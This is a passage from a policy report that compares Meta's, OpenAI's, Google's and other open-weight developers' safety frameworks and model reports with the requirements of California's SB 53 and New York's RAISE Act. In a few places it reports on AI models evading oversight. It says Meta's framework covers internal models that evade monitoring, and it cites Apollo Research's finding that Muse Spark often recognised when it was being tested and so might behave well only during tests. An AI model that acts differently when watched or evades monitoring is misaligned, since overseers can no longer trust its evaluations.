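| Critical safety incidents | "identifying incidents from both internal and external sources" | Thin. Meta gives no deadlines and doesn't discuss downloaded copies. |
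| Internal governance | "Chief AI Officer oversees the design, implementation, and operation" | Covered, with named roles and a reporting route for employees |
| Risk from internal use | "regularly assess the potential for catastrophic risk from internal use" | Covered, including models that evade monitoring |

Meta addresses all ten matters at least briefly, so a claim that it had left one out would probably fail in California. The entries on standards, outside assessors and incidents are the most likely to need more detail for New York by 1 January 2027.

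The table doesn't show that Meta's security promise is weaker for more dangerous models. Meta promises stronger protection for the weights without qualification at the High level, but at the Critical level it promises protection only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

### Reports on the closed Muse Spark models

Meta promises to publish what it calls a preparedness report for each release of a "Frontier AI" model, open or closed, "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". SB 53 is stricter, since it requires a transparency report by the time of deployment.

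Meta's first report, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after Meta launched the model. If Muse Spark was above the compute threshold and the report was Meta's only account of its risk assessments, the report was late. Meta could argue that an earlier version existed, since its post of 8 April refers to the report as though it had already been written. It could also argue that the post itself was a sufficient summary, because it gave some results, including a finding that the model lacked the autonomy needed to escape control, and the law sets no minimum length for a summary. But the post doesn't describe the role of outside evaluators, so it would be incomplete without another document.

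| Model | Release in 2026 | Date of Meta's report | Meta's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | 28 April | Acceptable remaining risk when used within Meta AI |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Gradually, from April | 3 June | Same risk levels as Muse Spark |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 9 July | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after them |

Contemplating is a mode in which several copies of Muse Spark work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers fewer tests than the original report. SB 53 probably didn't require a separate report for Contemplating, because the mode uses the same model in a different way. The report was still useful, since several copies working together might manage an attack that one copy could not. The dates of the mode's launch and report come from systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*.

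Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* accompanied the first version of Muse Spark that Meta made generally available to outside developers through an API. Meta published the report on the day of release, so it would have met the law's deadline if the law applied.

Meta released version 1.2 on 5 August, and its developer site has since listed Muse Spark 1.3. Meta's framework requires a new report for a new version if Meta used substantially more computing power, if the model crossed a risk threshold, or if significant changes made it materially more capable in a dangerous field. Tenten reports that version 1.2 gained about 9.6 points on an independent index of agentic work but less than one point on coding. A gain in agentic work could matter for cyberattacks and loss of control, but general scores like these can't show whether version 1.2 met Meta's conditions for a new report.

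Social9's *Meta Launches Muse Spark* reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that the first Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Meta's framework lists the ability to recognise tests among those that could lead to loss of control.

Meta also used PropensityBench, a safety test from a group led by the University of Maryland. UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) explains that Meta's own scientists ran it. A transparency report should therefore not count this as third-party evaluation, even though outsiders designed the test.

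### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer's weights on 10 August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Hugging Face (2026) announced that day. The model has about 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark to run on consumer hardware.

*Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for the compressed versions, doesn't state the training compute, but Meta would have needed more than 560 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold with a model of this size. SB 53 therefore very probably required no transparency report, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. Meta's risk assessment was voluntary.

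In the card, Meta gives a different reason for placing Muse Glimmer outside its framework: the model is generally less capable than Muse Spark. That addresses only the capability part of Meta's "Frontier AI" definition. The definition also includes any model above the compute threshold, whatever its capability, so Meta should have stated that Muse Glimmer was below the threshold.

Under this part of the definition, Meta compares a new model's capabilities mainly with those of its existing models and the most advanced models elsewhere. A company that keeps its best model closed could therefore release the weights of a slightly weaker one and treat it as outside the framework, even though people can retrain the weaker model. However, the framework still covers a model that is at least as advanced as an earlier one that Meta found dangerous without safeguards.

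Meta assessed Muse Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk areas. It tested only the chemical and biological risks directly. On ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, Muse Glimmer scored 80.2 percent, above two open models of similar size and just below the much larger Kimi K3 at 81.9 percent. On a virology test, Muse Glimmer scored 37 percent and Kimi K3 scored 48 percent. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because larger open models were more capable, which is a marginal-risk argument. Meta also used a set of tests based on the obstacles that real attackers face.

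Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from Muse Spark's. This is the weakest part of the assessment, because Meta's report on Muse Spark concerned its use within Meta AI, where nobody outside the company could retrain it. A smaller model may well be safe, but a closed model's rating isn't good evidence of what people can do with a retrained open one. For open-weight releases, Meta's own framework calls for cybersecurity tests after fine-tuning. The card gives no results for a version of Muse Glimmer retrained for dangerous tasks, and it mentions no outside evaluator in the risk assessment.

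The card would also have needed a few additions to serve as a transparency report. It gives the month of release but not the day, and it states that the training data covered more than 100 languages without listing the ones the model supports. It also appears to have an unfilled placeholder where the link to Meta's usage policy should be. These gaps would be minor in a voluntary document but could make a required report incomplete.

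### Muse Spark Open

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for coding and agentic work that can run on Apple desktop computers. According to CNA, two of these computers are enough, so a small group could run the model without a cloud provider noticing.

Muse Spark Open falls within Meta's framework even if it is below the legal threshold. Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 High before safeguards. Version 1.2 is later and generally stronger, so its open release is very likely "equally or more advanced" than a model Meta had already found dangerous without safeguards, which brings it within Meta's definition of "Frontier AI". Meta also lists the move from a closed service to open weights as an example of when it will update a preparedness report.

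Meta gave the model extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services, according to Arab48, which cites SiliconANGLE. On the day of release, PyTorch announced software support for fine-tuning the model and for further reinforcement learning. Such tools are normal for adapting an open model, but an attacker could realistically use them to retrain it, and Meta's framework requires the company to consider that possibility.

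To release Muse Spark Open under that framework, Meta needed to find either that the model posed moderate or lower risk without safeguards, or that its safeguards would withstand retraining. The first finding might be possible if Meta had removed dangerous knowledge from the model. A finding of moderate risk for the hosted version would not be enough.

It is unclear whether California could enforce this promise. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework, with no exception for promises that go further than the law requires. But the statute describes a framework that applies to "frontier models", so Meta could argue that its promises about smaller models are voluntary. The ban on false statements about following the framework is not limited to frontier models, so if Meta is a large frontier developer, the ban would cover any false claim that this release complied.

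Anyone checking the release should look for an updated preparedness report and compare its date with 15 October. The report should give results for a version that Meta retrained in biology and cybersecurity and explain which safeguards remain in a downloaded copy.

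## What other open-weight developers have published

A developer that has published no safety report hasn't necessarily broken the law, because its model may be below the compute threshold or may have come out before the law took effect. If the developer hasn't published its training compute, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the law required a report. The table therefore lists what each developer has published separately from whether the laws cover the release. A company whose open models all fall outside the laws may still have to publish a framework because of a closed model.

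Two outside sources help show which developers have a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a METR survey, lists twelve companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. "Unconfirmed" in the table marks a point to check in the developer's own documents, and doesn't mean that the developer published nothing.

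| Developer | Framework and date | Names SB 53? | Open-weight release | Catastrophic-risk results published with it? | Is the release covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large American companies* | | | | | |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Yes | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Yes, in a model card and a separate study | No |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Only in a footnote link | Gemma 4 (2026) | None in the model card's safety results | Very probably not |
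| xAI | Published by December 2025 | Unconfirmed | Grok 2 (2025) | Unconfirmed | No |
| Microsoft | Published by December 2025 | Unconfirmed | Phi-4 | Unconfirmed | No |
| NVIDIA | Published by December 2025 | Unconfirmed | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| *Foreign developers* | | | | | |
| Mistral | No full framework by June 2026 | Not applicable | Mistral Large 4 | Unconfirmed | Very probably not |
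| DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | Not applicable | V4.1 Flash | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; R1 was not |
| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | Not applicable | Qwen 3.8 Max | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; Qwen3-235B was not |
| Z.ai | None by June 2026 | Not applicable | GLM-5.3 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; GLM-5 was not |
| Moonshot | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Kimi K3 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; Kimi K2.5 was not |
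| Xiaomi | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | MiMo-V2-Flash (2025) | Unconfirmed | No |
| *Status unclear* | | | | | |
| Beam's developer | Open Safety Framework | Unconfirmed | Beam (2026) | Yes, in a technical report | Unconfirmed |

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two safety frameworks, but only the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is its frontier AI framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how the company's practices fit the new legal requirements. The framework makes a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with SB 53. It also serves as a summary of OpenAI's safety measures for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

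OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework, which it says may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. The newer framework covers only models above SB 53's threshold and those that pose systemic risk under EU law. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is below California's threshold and very likely below the EU's.

OpenAI's promises about an open model of that size are therefore in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI released a similar model next year without testing a retrained version, it might violate that framework, but California would have trouble treating this as a breach of SB 53 because OpenAI has named a different document as its legal framework. Meta would find it harder to separate its promises this way because it put them all in one document.

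The newer framework would apply if OpenAI released the weights of a larger model, but it doesn't mention open weights. The closest passage is a promise to choose safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". OpenAI decides whether it needs more safeguards partly by monitoring after launch, including automated detection and human review, which suits a hosted model better than a downloaded one.

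Other parts of the framework would suit an open release better. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what users might achieve, which is sensible when anyone can retrain the model. It won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and it promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release might fail. For an open release, the obvious condition is that someone retrains the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so OpenAI would have to consider this before publishing the weights.

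The incident section is also realistic about downloaded models. OpenAI says it may learn of incidents through sources including users, regulators, the press and activity outside its own platform, and it doesn't promise to detect them all. It is more specific than Meta about the standards that inform its approach, naming ISO 42001 and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST.

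A company that copied only OpenAI's passage on severe harm would have too narrow a definition. The passage refers to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages", whereas SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. This probably isn't a problem for OpenAI, because the document's introduction adopts the statutory meaning of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI doesn't name New York's RAISE Act in the framework. It doesn't have to, but some sections may be too brief for a law that requires detail. On outside assessment, for example, OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from experts and gives examples of what they might do.

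### What OpenAI published with gpt-oss

OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report for gpt-oss, partly because it released the model in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. It still published one of the fullest risk assessments of any open-weight model. The model card and a separate study of retrained versions describe the tests, the results and the role of outside reviewers, which are three of the four subjects that a large developer must now summarize for a covered model.

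OpenAI called the document a model card rather than a system card because others would build the models into their own systems. SB 53 accepts either, so the name has no legal effect.

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that businesses can use to apply their own content rules. heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model* describes them as a preview, available to download under the Apache 2.0 licence. Calling the release a preview wouldn't exempt it, but the models probably fall below the compute threshold, so OpenAI wouldn't have owed a report. They are versions of gpt-oss, and OpenAI would have needed at least another 8.5 × 10^25 operations to push the larger one over the threshold.

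### Google's framework and Gemma

Google is more open than OpenAI about how it might decide to release weights, but it published less about the risks of its latest open models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of a document that Google first issued in 2024. It mentions SB 53 only in a footnote that links to an Anthropic page. A framework doesn't have to name the law, but without a statement like OpenAI's, readers can't tell from this document whether Google treats it as the framework that binds the company in California.

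Google also defines frontier models as those whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", whereas SB 53 uses a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose Google trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and releases its weights in 2028, when its best models are far stronger. SB 53 would still require Google's framework to cover the older model, but Google's own definition might exclude it. Google DeepMind says it may check models behind the frontier for important new abilities.

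Before releasing a model whose misuse could cause severe harm, Google requires that the remaining risk from deployment be acceptable and that the security of the weights be adequate. Google can meet the security condition without its recommended protections if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Open release requires some exception like this, because published weights can't be kept secret. But Google doesn't explain how it would weigh the benefits or promise to publish its reasons.

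The condition about deployment risk still applies to an open release. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards, so it would need to show that the risk was acceptable without them. One option would be the marginal-risk argument, since Google considers the added risk likely to be low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

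The exception for open release also extends to models that can do AI research. Google's highest level covers a model that could fully automate the work of any of its teams trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. Google recommends "exceptional security" for such a model, yet the framework would let Google publish the weights if it thought the benefits outweighed the risks and the deployment risk was acceptable. Google is unlikely to do this soon, but if it relies on this framework in New York, it should explain what evidence would justify using the exception.

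The model card for Gemma 4, Google's latest family of open models, is much less informative. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* states that the models go through "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as the company's closed Gemini models, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the claim. The evaluations in the card cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google reports "minimal policy violations" without giving rates, and it presents no results on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control alongside these evaluations.

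Google ran these tests without safety filters, which makes the results more relevant to a downloaded copy. However, testing without filters doesn't measure how a model behaves after someone has trained away its refusals.

Google DeepMind published a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model. The report covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and has a more exploratory section on models that act against their developer's intentions. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page linked to the report but listed no equivalent for Gemma. Gemma and Gemini may well go through the same content tests, but these documents don't show whether Gemma also went through the catastrophic-risk tests.

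Google very probably owed no report on Gemma 4. The largest version has 30.7 billion parameters, so Google would have needed about 543 trillion training tokens to cross the compute threshold. If the laws did cover Gemma 4, the model card's safety section would be inadequate because it doesn't summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk. The description of the model would also be incomplete, because it gives no release date in the overview and mentions support for more than 35 languages without naming them.

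The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also commits to "monitoring downstream model usage". This is harmless in a technical report on a model the laws don't cover, but in a framework required by law, Google would need to say which uses it can monitor.

### xAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA

xAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA are all on METR's list of companies with a published safety policy. The list doesn't show that any of them is a large frontier developer, because the companies on it published their policies before SB 53 took effect, and many did so voluntarily.

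The contents of xAI's policy matter most because Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 exceeds the compute threshold. The Future of Life Institute criticised xAI for having no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to a deployment decision. If that is right, xAI's framework is weak on two of the ten matters SB 53 lists: applying safeguards in response to assessments, and reviewing them before deployment. California requires developers only to describe their approach, so a framework with a weak procedure may still comply, but one that omitted the subject would not.

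Microsoft and NVIDIA easily exceed the revenue threshold, so each is a large frontier developer if it has trained a model above the compute threshold, whether open or closed. Microsoft's open Phi-4 is below the compute threshold, because a model with 14 billion parameters would need almost 1,200 trillion training tokens to reach it. NVIDIA's older Nemotron model was also below it, but Nemotron 3 Ultra needs a separate estimate.

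### Foreign developers

None of the six foreign developers in the table is on METR's list from December 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no published safety framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. The institute didn't assess Moonshot or Xiaomi, so its index can't show whether they have published anything since METR's list.

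The missing frameworks are a breach of SB 53 only if the companies are large frontier developers. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so its status depends only on training compute. Qwen3-235B was well below the threshold, but one model above it would be enough, even if Alibaba kept that model closed. If Alibaba hasn't published the training compute of its largest models, its status is unknown. For DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the revenue of the company and its affiliates also matters.

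A company without a published framework may still do safety work. The Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with useful systems for responding to incidents and managing risks from internal use. It found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and had separate teams for model safety and company-wide safety. A framework would have to describe both kinds of work, so these companies would already have some material for one.

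The institute's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. Complying with Chinese rules doesn't satisfy SB 53, which requires a framework about catastrophic risk on the developer's own website. A company could reuse its Chinese documents if they covered those risks. AGORA's copy of SB 53 doesn't specify a language, but it requires the company to publish the framework "clearly and conspicuously". A version that most Californians couldn't read would be hard to defend, so a Chinese or French developer should publish one in English too.

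In November 2026, after the institute had finished collecting evidence, Z.ai and Concordia AI published an open-weight risk framework. It recommends practices to developers in general, so it probably wouldn't count as Z.ai's own framework unless Z.ai committed to following it.

Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of safeguard in the technical reports that open-weight developers publish with their models. None of the reports described a staged release or a way to trace copies. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3 in stages. The survey covered only what developers reported, so a company may have taken precautions that it didn't mention.

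### Beam and the smaller American developers

A technical report can contain a much fuller risk assessment than Gemma's card. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, rates the open model's effect as "Limited" in four areas: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Beam's developer assessed the model under a document called the Open Safety Framework and used outside evaluations to support some of its conclusions.

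The report compares Beam with twelve other open models, including gpt-oss-120b, Muse Glimmer and Kimi K3. The developer ran each model at its highest reasoning setting and allowed up to 65,536 tokens of output per call, which matters because a model with too little room to reason may look less capable than it is. The comparison is most useful for judging marginal risk, while comparisons with closed models or human experts, like those OpenAI made for gpt-oss, are more informative about total risk.

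On one of its four knowledge tests, the developer also reported how often each model refused and how accurate it was when it answered. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 dangerous questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 45 percent overall, but 75 percent on the questions it answered. The second figure is a better guide to what the model knows, and so to what people might get from an open-weight model after removing its refusals. That figure could still be too high if the refused questions are harder than the rest, or too low if extra training teaches the model more.

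A developer using the *Beam Model Technical Report* as a template for a transparency report would need to check two things. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as crimes such as extortion that a model might commit without human oversight, but the report's four areas leave these out. A large developer must also summarise the other steps it took to follow its framework. Whether the laws required any of this for Beam depends on the model's training compute and its developer's revenue. OpenAI published a detailed safety report for a model that the laws don't cover, so the existence of such a report isn't evidence that they cover a model.

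Smaller American developers may have to publish much less. Reflection AI is a start-up that aims to build open frontier models, and Ai2 is a non-profit research institute that releases training data and code along with its weights. If either trained a model above the compute threshold while its revenue stayed below $500 million, it would have to publish only the basic transparency report. A model card made up mostly of benchmark scores could comply if it also contained the seven required items.

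Money from investors isn't revenue, so a start-up could raise billions of dollars to train a model and still legally count as a smaller developer. Ai2's releases are easier to classify than most, because anyone can work out the training compute from its published data and code. Neither Ai2's non-profit status nor New York's exception for universities exempts it.

### Independent comparisons

No known independent study has scored developers against SB 53. The two closest comparisons grade companies' safety practices rather than their compliance with the law.

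For its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Five of the nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also answered a survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

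OpenAI received a C+ for safety frameworks, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Overall, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with a D+, and Mistral came last. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, had the highest grades for safety frameworks and overall.

These grades don't measure legal compliance. Z.ai and Alibaba scored slightly above an F on safety frameworks even though neither had published one, whereas a large frontier developer without one would be in breach. The index also counts military work and support for outside safety research, which SB 53 doesn't regulate. One indicator, on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, is directly relevant to open weights, but the institute placed it under current harms, so it doesn't affect the safety framework grade.

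*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18 percent. Most companies scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. Microsoft and two others received 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail, and Anthropic received 75 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits.

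SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance, but not to have a risk executive or an internal audit, so a company could score badly on both criteria and still comply. The scores also date from December 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published new frameworks since, and Meta's now names the people responsible for risk.

A study of compliance would have to establish whether the laws covered each company and model before scoring any documents. Otherwise it might penalize DeepSeek for not publishing a transparency report on R1, which never needed one, and credit Meta for an on-time report on a model that may be below the threshold.
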